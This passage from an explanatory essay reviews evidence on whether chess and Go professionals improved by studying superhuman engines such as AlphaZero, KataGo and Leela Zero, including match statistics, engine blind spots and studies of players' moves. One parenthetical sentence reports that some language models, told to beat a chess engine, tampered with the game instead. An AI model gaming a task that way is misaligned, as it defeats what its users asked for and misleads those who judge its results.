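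Some players are more optimistic. *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Lee himself said Go had shown that people's ability rises quickly as they understand and learn from AI. Shin studies with KataGo every day, but *"AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (이데일리, 2026) reports that after losing the first game of his match against it, he stopped imitating AI and went back to playing his own Go, which evidently included the flying dagger.

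## The record in chess: engine novelties, their adoption and their refutation

Chess professionals began preparing with strong engines about twenty years before Go professionals could. The early engines had faults that a good player could recognise, while today's are stronger than any human in every kind of position. Much of the record concerns *novelties*, the moves at which a game first departs from all previously recorded games. Players usually prepare a novelty at home with an engine and save it for a particular opponent.

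### Faults that players learned to discount

Until 2017, nearly every strong engine evaluated positions with a formula that people had written. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the one in Stockfish as a weighted sum,

v = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f measures a feature of the position, such as the difference in pawn count or king safety, and each w is a weight that programmers chose with the help of automatic tuning. Stockfish searched ahead, played out pending captures, and applied the formula to the positions it reached.

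The *horizon effect* arises because an engine has to stop searching somewhere. Suppose a black bishop has taken a pawn near the corner of White's position, and White's other pawns have shut it in. White's king can attack the bishop next turn and take it the turn after. An engine that searches four half-moves ahead, two by each side, finds that the bishop is lost. But if Black first attacks White's queen with a pawn and the queen takes it, the bishop isn't captured until the sixth half-move. The engine now finds only the loss of the pawn, which scores better than losing the bishop, so it gives up the pawn and then loses the bishop too. A player can expose this error by playing the engine's moves on the board and letting it search again.

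An engine's tendency to overvalue material comes from the weights in its evaluation formula. Suppose Black's queen can take a pawn on one side of the board while White's pieces gather around Black's king on the other. If the formula adds 1 point for the pawn and deducts 0.6 for the danger to the king, the engine takes the pawn. That deduction may be about right on average but far too small when the queen is the only piece that could have defended the king. If White's attack takes fifteen moves, the search may not look far enough ahead to find the mistake.

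Engines also misjudged fortresses, which are defensive positions that hold even against a large advantage. For example, White may have a king, a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board against a lone king in the corner where the pawn would promote. White is 4 points ahead by the usual count, but the game is a draw if the bishop moves on squares of the opposite colour to that corner, because White can't drive the king out. Tablebases now cover this ending. Larger fortresses, behind rows of locked pawns, are harder for an engine because every continuation it searches ends with the same large advantage.

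*Diversifying AI* (2023) singles out the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura for his successes against modern engines. In a 2008 blitz game against the engine Rybka, Nakamura blocked the position and waited. Rybka evaluated its position as better, opened the game to avoid a draw under the fifty-move rule, and lost.

Trusting an engine could lose a game. In the eighth game of the 2004 world championship match, Vladimir Kramnik gave up his queen against Péter Leko to advance a pawn towards promotion. Kramnik's team had prepared the line with an engine that rated it as winning. Leko had every reason to look for a refutation, and during the game he found a quiet queen move that the engine had missed. Kramnik resigned seven moves later.

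For some years, a grandmaster could add something to an engine's analysis. *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025), a study of professional chess that draws on 271 hours of tournament commentary, quotes a former world championship challenger on how this changed. Ten years earlier, the player would have been happy to use an ordinary laptop and a grandmaster's knowledge against a supercomputer, but by 2024 doubted that a human with a supercomputer would do better than the supercomputer alone.

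### AlphaZero against Stockfish

AlphaZero replaced the handwritten formula with a neural network that had learned chess entirely from self-play. In December 2017, DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish over 100 games, winning 28 and drawing 72. It often sacrificed pawns and even pieces for an advantage that took dozens of moves to appear.

Several experts suspected that the test had exaggerated AlphaZero's strength. Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, collected their reactions, including a detailed list of objections from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors:

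- **Time.** Both programs had a fixed minute per move. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it recognise critical positions and spend longer on them, which it couldn't do here.
- **Settings.** Stockfish ran 64 search threads, far more than anyone had properly tested, with only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined.
- **Version.** The Stockfish in the match was a year old.

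Nakamura objected to the hardware, comparing the match to one between Google's supercomputer and a laptop. Romstad predicted that normal conditions would produce many more draws.

A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) reported a much larger match under conditions close to those of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main tournament for engines.

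| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads | 44 processor cores, as in TCEC |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.5% |

Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84% of games. AlphaZero's 64% score in the first match corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo rating points, and its 57.5% score in 2018 to about 52. The odd conditions of the first match may therefore account for roughly half of AlphaZero's margin, but they don't explain why it won. Luck doesn't explain it either, since the standard error of the 2018 score is only about 0.6 percentage points if the games were independent.

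AlphaZero also beat a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and a version with a strong opening book, a stored library of opening moves. The hardware is harder to equalise because the two programs run on different kinds of chip. But AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, which is much like running AlphaZero on hardware ten times slower. *AlphaZero really is that good* (McGourty, 2018) reports that Stockfish came out ahead only when AlphaZero had a thirtieth of the time or less.

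DeepMind ran all of these matches itself and never released AlphaZero. The independent replication came from Leela Chess Zero, which volunteers built from the published design. Leela narrowly lost its first TCEC final against Stockfish, then won the next one in May 2019 by 53½ to 46½, which made the total over both finals 103–97, according to *TCEC15*. Leela won 14 games in the second final and lost 7. One of two equal engines would win at least 14 of 21 decisive games about one time in ten by luck alone, so the final doesn't show that Leela was stronger. It does show that an engine of AlphaZero's kind, with different makers and under someone else's conditions, could match the best conventional engine. (An outside organiser also makes sure that both sides actually play chess. In 2025, researchers found that some language models told to beat an engine tampered with the game instead.)

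Conventional engines still had room to improve, however. Stockfish regained the TCEC title in October 2019, and soon afterwards its developers released a version that they rated 150 Elo points above the one that had lost to AlphaZero. That version still used a handwritten formula. *Diversifying AI* notes that almost all modern engines have since switched to neural networks.

The suspicion of a test artifact was therefore partly correct, and new matches could measure how much the artifact mattered. But because these matches compared complete programs, they couldn't show which of AlphaZero's unusual ideas had helped it win.

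### The march of the rook's pawn

Early in most games, each player castles, a move that puts the king near a corner behind a row of pawns. AlphaZero tended to advance the pawn on the edge of the board towards the enemy king, often before finishing its other preparations. When this "rook's pawn" is two squares from the opponent's back row, it takes escape squares from the king and can support an attack much later. Conventional wisdom held that a player should occupy the centre first, and that early pawn moves at the edge were slow and could weaken the player's position.

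*Game Changer* (Sadler and Regan, 2019) devotes a chapter to the idea. Matthew Sadler is a grandmaster and former British champion, and Natasha Regan is a Woman International Master. They had access to DeepMind's team and to many more games than it had published, and could ask for experiments to test their explanations of AlphaZero's play. The book came out in January 2019, during an elite tournament at Wijk aan Zee.

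Nielsen (2019), who headed the analysis team of then world champion Magnus Carlsen, describes a later game in *When Magnus met AlphaZero*. At a tournament in Shamkir that spring, Shakhriyar Mamedyarov could have pushed a rook's pawn deep into Carlsen's position. He instead built up pressure behind it in the traditional way, and the game was drawn. Neither the live commentators nor the players at the press conference mentioned the push. Nielsen thinks AlphaZero would probably have played it. Stockfish initially gave the push a low rating, then rated it and several other moves as leading to an equal position.

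Two months later, in Stavanger, Carlsen used the idea against Mamedyarov. While Mamedyarov's queen took a pawn on the far side of the board, Carlsen advanced his rook's pawn three times in a row and shut a black bishop in the corner beside its king. Nielsen considers Black strategically lost there, despite the extra pawn and the lack of any immediate threat. A formula that overvalues material would misjudge this kind of position. Mamedyarov still managed to draw.

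Human players have continued to use the rook's pawn march. In Matthew Sadler's *A model Grunfeld for White*, it is already a well-known theme in human chess, and Lichess' *Shankland's AlphaZero Attack in the London System* describes a 2025 game in which the American grandmaster Sam Shankland had a rook's pawn deep in his opponent's position by move 10. This continued use, along with a clear explanation of why the march works, is better evidence of a genuine discovery than one player's success would be.

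The idea's value is harder to judge, because a real discovery can still decide few games. Carlsen said in June 2019 that he had become "a very different player in terms of style", but he credited the Russian grandmaster Daniil Dubov as well as AlphaZero. A paper by the economists Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta concludes that at least Carlsen learned and adopted new ideas from AlphaZero. In *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), a Marginal Revolution post about the paper, the economist Tyler Cowen accepts that the rook's pawn is often stronger than people had thought. But he expects the overall gain in the quality of play to be barely noticeable, and much smaller than the gain from finding more good players through the internet.

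### A sacrifice from a position AlphaZero disliked

Carlsen used another idea from *Game Changer* against Wesley So in Stavanger. Playing Black, he sacrificed a pawn on move 10 to open lines and gain time, where players had normally moved a knight. Nielsen calls the concept amazing but explains that AlphaZero had not reached the position through its own play. Its operators had started it after Black's ninth move as an experiment, and it rated the sacrifice as the best option in a position it evaluated as unfavorable.

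AlphaZero's choice of the sacrifice shows only that it rated the move above Black's other tenth moves. A student who saw only the sacrifice might mistake it for an endorsement of the whole opening. The same mistake is possible with any engine move from a position that a person has set up.

Carlsen also had a different objective from AlphaZero's. The game was an "Armageddon", a fast tie-break in which Black has less time but needs only a draw to win. Both players made inaccurate moves, and Carlsen drew by repeating the position. That won him the tie-break, but it is weak evidence of whether the sacrifice is sound.

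Carlsen's castling that year is a milder case. Sadler and Regan had found that AlphaZero gave more weight to free squares around its king than traditional engines did. Against Levon Aronian in Zagreb, Carlsen castled to the side where he had few pawns left. Everyone who had reached the position before had castled the other way. His king had four free squares to Aronian's two, and the open side gave Carlsen more freedom to attack. Aronian defended well and drew. Nielsen considers the move interesting and playable, but says it would be bold to call it better than the traditional plan.

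### The Berlin Defence and the luck of training

In the Ruy Lopez, White's bishop attacks a black knight on the third move. For a long time, Black usually replied by pushing the pawn at the edge of the board to challenge the bishop. The Berlin Defence, which brings out the other knight instead, was considered slightly worse. Kramnik was ahead of the engines when he revived it for his 2000 world championship match against Garry Kasparov. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) notes that playing it then required trust in instinct and human judgement, whereas modern engines rate most of the resulting positions as equal.

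In the training games behind the 2018 paper, the Berlin was AlphaZero's most common opening, which McGourty took as a vindication of Kramnik. Nielsen found it hard to see any explanation except that the Berlin was "a good or even optimal choice". McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, supply another. They trained AlphaZero four times, changing only the random starting values of its network, and recorded how much probability each network gave to Black's replies:

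| Reply to the Ruy Lopez | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin Defence | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Traditional pawn move | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

Two training runs settled firmly on the Berlin and two on the traditional move. McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between the replies, so a slight early preference probably grew as each network played its preferred move more often. The Berlin is a good defence, but AlphaZero's 90% preference for it over the alternative arose by chance in training.

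Retraining is a useful test for this kind of artifact. If an unorthodox idea appears in only one of four runs, an overseer should hesitate to call the conventional alternative a mistake. Even an idea that appears in all four could reflect a blind spot of self-play.

McGrath and colleagues also compared AlphaZero's development with about five centuries of human games. They measured the variety of first moves by their entropy,

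H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of each move. Raising 2 to the power H converts this into an equivalent number of equally popular moves. Among recorded human games from before 1800, H is 0.33, equivalent to only 1.3 moves, because nearly everyone began by pushing the pawn in front of the king two squares. By the end of the twentieth century, H had risen to 1.87, or about 3.7 moves. AlphaZero went the other way. It began with all 20 legal first moves equally likely and narrowed them to the equivalent of seven or eight, a figure that random exploration during training probably inflates.

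AlphaZero and human players arrived at many of the same openings, although humans started with one and added others while AlphaZero started with every possible opening and discarded most. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero discovered the twelve most common human openings and played them frequently during training. Like AlphaGo Zero's rediscovery of human joseki, this is independent support for expert practice. AlphaZero also tried and discarded some ideas. For instance, after both sides advance their king's pawns, it briefly favoured pushing the queen's pawn as well before switching to the standard knight move.

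The relative values of the pieces show a similar pattern. When McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from piece counts alone, the weights were close to the values beginners learn. Yet DeepMind's *AlphaZero* describes the program as placing less value on material than other engines. Both can be true because the traditional values are good averages, and AlphaZero was better at recognising the positions where they don't apply.

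### Why players adopt a novelty, and why they drop it

A novelty can succeed because it is good or because the opponent hasn't seen it. Suppose a standard line scores 55% for White. A novelty scores 65% against opponents who don't know the right reply but only 40% against those who do. If one opponent in five finds the reply, the novelty averages 60%, so White should play it even though it is unsound. Once the game is published and four in five know the reply, the average falls to 45%, and White should go back to the standard line.

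In a survey for *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a paper on chess playing styles, every respondent agreed that surprise and variability remain crucial in games between people. Anicker reports that some players deliberately play slightly inferior moves to get their opponents out of engine preparation as soon as possible. A move's popularity is therefore poor evidence of its quality, and so is its disappearance, since even a sound novelty stops being a surprise.

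Players also avoid good moves that they can't follow up. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) finds that engines often recommend sequences that most players can't handle. Even professionals struggle with this. A commentator at the 2024 world championship, whom Anicker quotes, said that preparation is hard because "your assistant, the computer, is far, far too strong for you." A player who has memorised twenty engine moves may go wrong on the next. Aronian told Doggers in 2017 that he was using a five-year-old program and cared more about getting positions that suited him than about having the strongest engine, because he would have to play the positions himself.

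In chess, as in Go, agreement among professionals is not independent of the engines. Chess used to have rival schools with different principles, and Anicker argues that there is now only one, in which players learn from engines. Even a player's "accuracy" is normally measured by agreement with an engine, so a human move that was better than the engine's choice would count as an inaccuracy.

Anicker concludes that engines are now the only recognised authority on whether a move is objectively good, and that players can reject an engine's line as unsuitable but can't improve on it. This describes the profession well, and trusting engines is usually sensible, but their authority doesn't prove that their evaluations are correct. Those evaluations change between generations, as they did for the Berlin, and *Diversifying AI* reports that people still regularly post positions that current engines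 misjudge.

### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players send moves over the internet and have days to think about each one. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines, so neither side has to remember its preparation or find difficult moves unaided. An opponent can run an engine on a novelty for days and direct it into lines it initially discarded. This makes correspondence chess a much harder test of a novelty's soundness than a tournament game, where a bad novelty may survive because the opponent has only an hour to refute it.

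Almost all games between top correspondence players now end in draws, so a line that repeatedly loses at this level is probably unsound. A line that keeps drawing is probably defensible, but perhaps only with moves that no human would find at the board, so a tournament player may still be right to avoid it.

So many draws make it difficult to rank the sound lines. If one defence loses 2% of its games and another loses 4%, detecting that difference reliably would take about 1,100 games with each. Engine-against-engine games are quicker to produce, but *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) identifies sampling error, draws and the strength of the engines as sources of uncertainty in rankings based on them.

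Correspondence players also use much the same engines as everyone else, so a shared blind spot could survive their analysis. Games between engines with different designs offer a partial check. In a variation of the French Defence, AlphaZero once developed a knight to the edge of the board, although almost everyone before had moved it towards the centre. *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal* notes that another engine, AllieStein, later played the same move against Stockfish when it was free to pick its own moves. The grandmaster David Bronstein had suggested the idea long before, but hardly anyone had followed it up.

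## Did human experts improve? The observational studies

If engines have taught professionals good moves, professionals should now play better than they did before 2016. Go is a good game for checking this because databases hold many decades of complete professional games. Players are also not allowed to consult an engine during a match, so any change in their moves must come from what they learned beforehand. But nobody knows the right move in most positions, so researchers looking for improvement in Go have mostly scored the moves with an engine.

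### Seventy-one years of professional games

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, scored 5.8 million decisions that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. (Minkyu Shin, the lead researcher, is not the player Shin Jinseo.) Their Decision Quality Index compares the player's move with the one KataGo would have chosen:

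DQI = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move).

Suppose KataGo gives a player a 54% chance of winning after its preferred move and a 51% chance after the move she played. KataGo's move would score 100, and hers scores 97 because it lowers her chance of winning by three percentage points.

The Novelty Index is 60 minus the number of the first move that departs from all earlier games. Chess players would call that move the novelty. If a game's first nine moves had been played before in the same order but the tenth had not, its index is 50.

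Decision quality barely changed from 1950 to 2016, which surprised Shin and colleagues, and then rose sharply. Novelty had been falling for decades, as it tends to when each new game adds to the stock of known sequences, but it jumped at about the same time. (Players can leave known whole-board sequences earlier even while choosing from fewer corner patterns.)

To connect the two changes, the paper estimates a regression:

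DQI = 0.598 × After − 0.608 × Novel + 0.515 × (After × Novel) + controls.

"After" is 1 for moves played after superhuman AI arrived and 0 for earlier ones. "Novel" is 1 for the single move at which a game becomes new. The controls allow for differences between players and between early and late moves. Taking an ordinary move from before AI as the baseline, the coefficients give these averages:

| | Before AI | After AI |
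|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.598 |
| Novel moves | −0.608 | +0.505 |

Before AI, the move that left known play was 0.608 points worse than other moves, and afterwards it was 0.093 points worse. The abstract reports that novel moves "became associated with higher decision quality". That is true compared with earlier novel moves, but novel moves were still slightly worse than other moves of the same period.

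The title credits novelty with the improvement, but the regression supports this less than one might expect. Each game has only one novel move, so about one in 60 decisions is a novel move. Novel moves gained 1.11 points on average and the others gained 0.60, so the novel moves themselves supplied only about 3% of the total gain. An early departure may also lead to positions that players handle better, but this regression doesn't measure that.

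### Memorised moves or better judgement

A player who has memorised KataGo's openings will score well without understanding them. This matters to an overseer, because experts who understand a move can judge it for themselves, while experts who have memorised it can only repeat the engine's opinion. Shin and colleagues looked for improvement in places where memory should be little help:

- **Moves that KataGo would not have played.** About 40% of all the human moves matched KataGo's first choice. The quality of the remaining 60% also rose after AI arrived.
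- **Later moves.** By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had recorded before. Quality rose in moves 21 to 50 as well as in the first 20.
- **Replies to a departure.** Players also improved at answering an opponent who had just left KataGo's preferred line.
- **Novelty of their own.** Novelty still rose among moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also rose after the researchers added 600,000 moves from engine games to the database, dated just before AlphaGo, so that a human who copied those moves would no longer count as original.

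These tests make it very unlikely that professionals only recited openings. They are weaker evidence against memorising shorter sequences. A whole-board position can be new even if one corner contains a joseki the player recently learned from an engine. Engines also show several candidate moves, so a player who remembers the second-best one can make a good move that doesn't match KataGo's first choice.

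The study has no comparison group. The flat trend over the previous 66 years makes it hard to think of another cause for a sudden rise, but Shin and colleagues write that AI "may have prompted" players to explore. They leave open both whether AI increased novelty and whether novelty improved decisions.

### The first thirty moves

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, studied a shorter period in more detail. They took the first 30 moves of 24,973 major games from 2015 to 2019, a total of 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals. They scored each move with Leela Zero and averaged the loss in win rate over each player's 15 moves in each game.

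Before the engine Leela became available in February 2017, the average move gave a winning chance 2.47 percentage points lower than the engine's best move. Afterwards this gap was 0.756 points, or about 30%, smaller. Over 15 moves that would add up to 11 points of winning chance, although an opponent who had improved equally would cancel it out.

The improvement was gradual. When Choi and colleagues allowed for a trend, they found a gain of about 0.2 points in the first full quarter after the release, growing by about 0.12 points every quarter after that. Before the release, players had been improving by 0.007 points a quarter. This is roughly the pattern one would expect from people learning from a new tool. Moves that cut a player's winning chances by 10 points or more became about a third less common, and the average size of a player's worst mistake shrank by 22%.

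Players under 27 when the engine came out improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players, depending on the controls. Players at every skill level benefited. The bottom fifth closed as much as 49% of their gap to the engine, and the top tenth as much as 45%. That difference is small, but it contrasts with the record of corner patterns, where the strongest players changed their habits most, so adopting more of the engines' openings evidently did not guarantee greater improvement.

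The benefit was also largely confined to the opening. Younger players' extra improvement was 0.203 points over the first 30 moves but only 0.050 over the first 180. Choi and colleagues suggest that players have the most to learn when the board is nearly empty and they have to rely on rules of thumb. Another likely reason is that openings recur, unlike most middle-game positions, so players can study them at home.

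### Players who did not have the engines

Some other change around 2017, such as better coaching, could have improved professional play. One way to check is to compare players who had access to engines with similar players who did not have access at the time.

South Korea's military service provides such a group. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, studied 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020, again scored with Leela Zero. Most Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. Professionals doing their service could play at most about one tournament a month and had neither the time nor the computers to study with engines.

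The study separates two events. After March 2016, players could see AlphaGo's moves but not the reasons for them. From October 2017, they could run Leela Zero themselves and see which moves it considered, how it predicted the game would continue and how it evaluated their own ideas. Across all players, the gap between their play and the engine's hardly changed after the first event but narrowed clearly after the second, mostly in the first 50 moves.

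The comparison with the soldiers gives a similar result. After October 2017, the gap fell by 0.278 points more for players with access than for the soldiers (standard error 0.094). Between the two events, the difference was 0.076 points (standard error 0.133). Military service might itself have affected people's play, so the researchers also looked at players who served in 2015, before any players had access, and found no significant effect.

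This earlier study by Shin and colleagues concludes that people learn from an AI's reasoning and not from its moves alone. The first part of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain. The estimate for the AlphaGo period is imprecise enough to be compatible with a gain of 0.3 points, as large as the later gain. Players also had more time to learn by the later period. By then they could see the engine's reasoning and also test their own ideas on it, which a record of AlphaGo's games did not allow. Nate Morse, a Go teacher interviewed by Lantz, describes predicting that a certain idea will raise KataGo's score by half a point, finding that it lowers the score by three points, and then working out why.

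Choi and colleagues used older players as a comparison group for younger ones. Older players also had engines, so the younger players' extra improvement probably understates the full effect. The researchers also compared countries. Interest in AlphaGo was much lower in Japan than in China or South Korea, and Japanese players improved less.

In an earlier natural experiment in chess, players in Western Europe could buy chess computers from 1977, but Soviet players had to wait until 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023), as summarised by Choi and colleagues, used this delay to study 20,000 players between 1970 and 2000. Access to a chess computer improved performance, but only for players who were weaker than the machine. The computers helped because human practice partners were scarce, though they were imperfect substitutes because they didn't make human mistakes. Computers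 of that time had no superhuman moves for players to learn.

| Study | Measure of performance | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues, 2023 | KataGo's evaluations | None |
| Choi and colleagues, 2025 | Leela Zero's evaluations, and wins | Older players; players in Japan |
| Shin and colleagues, 2020 | Leela Zero's evaluations | Players in military service |
| Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023 | Performance in tournaments | Soviet players before 1989 |

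Choi and colleagues think practice does not explain the gains in Go, because professionals' moves did not improve after Crazy Stone was released in 2015. But Crazy Stone was rated below 2,000 on a scale where the best professionals were at about 3,800, so it was too weak to be much of a practice partner for them. The engines available since 2017 offer both better moves and a strong opponent at any hour, and the test with Crazy Stone can't separate these benefits.

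### Using an engine to judge its own students

The most serious objection to the Go studies is that they judged players' improvement with the same kind of engine the players had studied with. If engines overrate an opening move by two points, every professional who switches to it will appear to gain up to two points on that move, even if the switch makes no difference to the game. A rising score proves that people now play more like engines, which is proof of better play only if the engines are right about the moves in question.

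In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional secretly used an engine in an online tournament game, and she later confessed. Her average gap to Leela Zero was 1.02 points in that game, compared with 2.35 in her 51 other games. The 2020 paper presents this as support for its measure. The case shows that the measure can detect engine moves, but it would have detected them whether they were good or bad.

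Like accuracy scores in chess, the Decision Quality Index marks down any move that is better than the engine's choice. According to Morse, Shin Jinseo sometimes says in commentary on his own championship games that he believes a KataGo recommendation is wrong, and names the move he thinks is correct.

Most of the robustness checks in these papers make it more credible that engines caused the change, but they would have come out the same if the engines were wrong about which moves are good. Choi and colleagues, for example, varied the number of opening moves from 15 to 60, redrew the age groups, and confirmed that young and old players had not been diverging before 2017. The improvement in moves that KataGo would not have played is more relevant to whether the engines are right, but an engine that overrates a style of play will probably also overrate moves in that style that it would not have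 chosen.

Checking the result with a second engine helps somewhat. KataGo and Leela Zero have different developers and different rewards, and professionals improved according to both, so the result isn't a quirk of one program. But both engines learned by self-play and share at least one blind spot, which is ring-shaped groups of stones. These groups seldom matter in the first 30 moves, though a shared misjudgement about openings would be much harder to notice.

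The long flat stretch before 2016 is also a little worrying. Professionals spent those 66 years developing new openings, yet the index shows almost no progress. Perhaps there was none, but if there was, the index missed improvement that people achieved without engines, and it may partly measure resemblance to an engine.

The result of the game is a better check because it doesn't depend on an engine. The 2020 study compares winners with losers over the first 150 moves and finds average gaps of 3.43 points for winners and 3.88 for losers. Most of this difference follows from arithmetic, so it adds little independent support. If an engine rates a game as even at the start and has one player well ahead at move 150, it must have found larger losses in the other player's moves. A difference of 0.45 points per move over 75 moves comes to about 34 points, which is what we would see if the engine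 typically gave the eventual winner an 84% chance by move 150. The comparison therefore mainly shows that Leela Zero's evaluations at move 150 identify who is ahead, which they could do even if its evaluations of the opening were wrong.

Choi and colleagues use a more demanding test because they score only the first 30 moves, when the game is far from decided. Players who scored better on those moves were more likely to win, though this may be partly because strong players both open well and play well later.

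They also compared players' win rates. Professionals as a group can't win more games by improving, since every game has one loser, but those who improved more should beat those who improved less. Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015–2016 and 58.5% in 2017–2019. Ageing could explain part of that, since a 17-year-old professional, unlike a 50-year-old, usually gets stronger over the next few years. With controls, the estimated gain in younger players' win rate is 2.4 percentage points, and better opening moves account for about 19% of it.

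These gains are modest, but they are hard to explain if the new moves merely score well with engines. They could still come partly from surprise, as with chess novelties, if younger players knew new joseki that older ones didn't. If surprise were the only cause, the advantage should have faded once older players learned them too. Professionals' openings probably did improve, but measuring by how much requires trusting an engine. The chess study avoids this problem by measuring performance against other people, but it concerns practice against weaker machines, so it provides little evidence about whether superhuman moves are good.

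### Shin Jinseo's match against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul, with two black stones already on the board before KataGo's first move. He credits the program with helping him reach first place around 2020, although his rivals had it too.

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| 17 July | Shin resigned after 245 moves |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points |
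| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points |

이 (2026) reports the first result in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, 천 (2026) reports the second in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, and 강 (2026) reports the third in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. Kellin Pelrine had already defeated KataGo with the ring attack, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to do so. 천 more carefully describes Shin as the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game.

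A two-stone handicap helps people less than an engine's win rate would suggest. 信報 reports that Shin began the final game 18.5 points ahead, with a 99% chance of winning. But that win rate is an engine's estimate for when both sides play like engines, and people do much worse. Morse says that FineArt, a Chinese engine, gives professionals two stones in casual online games and still wins about 90% of them, perhaps slightly fewer against the very best. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*, Lee Sedol recalls losing to AI even with a two-stone start.

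If Shin had a 10% chance of winning each game, he would win at least two out of three only 2.8% of the time, so his real chance under these conditions was probably higher. At 30% per game, he would do so about 22% of the time, so he need not have been the favourite.

The conditions may explain much of the difference. In the FineArt games, both sides have a minute per move. Shin had much more time than KataGo, and 羊城晚报 reports that KataGo also had to stop calculating while he was thinking. KataGo has a mode for handicap games. Its developers trained it with one side searching more deeply than the other, so that it learned aggressive moves that a weaker opponent is likely to misread. Morse says this mode was off or turned down for the match, which probably made it easier for Shin to keep the game simple.

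KataGo opened the first game with a strange move, approaching a corner from unusually far away. By Morse's account, Shin thought the engine was trying to exploit him. He played too defensively, then overcompensated by starting a fight in the centre, and lost, which suggests that an expert's reaction to an unfamiliar move can do more damage than the move itself.

In the second game, KataGo's search evaluated Shin's "flying dagger" joseki as a complicated fight in which an opponent might make mistakes, but Shin had memorised the answers, largely from KataGo. In the third, he gave up a few points at a time to simplify the position. Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* quotes him as saying that "AI's weakness is that it is too perfect", because it does not gamble when it is behind.

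This was a weakness in the format and in how KataGo was set up, more than in its skill at Go. An engine that assumes its opponent will answer as well as it would has little reason to play a trick that such an opponent would refute, even if the trick might work against a human. But Shin's approach of keeping things simple is sound for anyone who is ahead, unlike the ring attack, which is specific to the opponent. It also depended on his playing extremely well. In the second game he survived a middle-game fight against the engine, which Morse says nobody had managed before.

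Morse thinks that Shin can read out sequences of moves at least as well as KataGo, but that KataGo is better at judging the resulting positions. Shin made a similar point in January 2019 after losing to the Korean engine HanDol, when he told Aju News that "there was a big difference in judgment."

Live in the Future subtracts the margin from the handicap in each of the three games to estimate how much better KataGo was, which gives only about 7 points for the last game. It warns that three games are far too few to test the idea. The subtraction also assumes that both sides would have played the same way without the handicap, but Shin gave up points for safety, which he could do only because he started ahead. He says that beating AI on even terms is impossible for now.

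The match is weak evidence about whether studying with engines improved human play, because nobody played this version of KataGo on these terms before professionals had engines to learn from. The sponsors plan to repeat the match every year, and Morse expects them to make KataGo stronger each time. If they do, the contest should stay close, but the results won't show whether the human has improved. Using an unchanged copy of the 2026 program on the same terms each year would make the matches duller but would measure human improvement much better.

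## Experiments in teaching and judging AI moves

Professionals learned from engines in their own time and by their own methods, so their game records can't show which ideas they picked up or how well they understood them. In a teaching experiment, researchers choose an idea from an engine, test experts on it, teach it to them, and test them again on new positions.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for knowledge that machines have and people lack, giving Move 37 as an example. They tried to teach what they found in AlphaZero to four of the world's best chess players. They searched the numbers inside AlphaZero's network, whereas earlier writers had picked out its ideas by studying its games. People who study the games tend to notice what they already have words for.

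### From a network's activity to a chess idea

When AlphaZero's network evaluates a position, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. One late layer produces 16,384 of them. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a weighted sum of these numbers. This isn't far-fetched, since McGrath and colleagues had already recovered many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although it had never seen a human game. The search for new concepts works like this:

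1. Take two versions of AlphaZero that differ in strength by 75 Elo points, and find positions where they prefer different moves. The stronger version probably learned whatever separates them late in training.
2. Let AlphaZero search from such a position. Record the activations along the line of play it prefers, and along lines that it considered but rated clearly lower.
3. Find a set of weights that gives the preferred line a higher total than the rejected lines at every step, while keeping the weights as small as possible.

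In symbols, the third step is to

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

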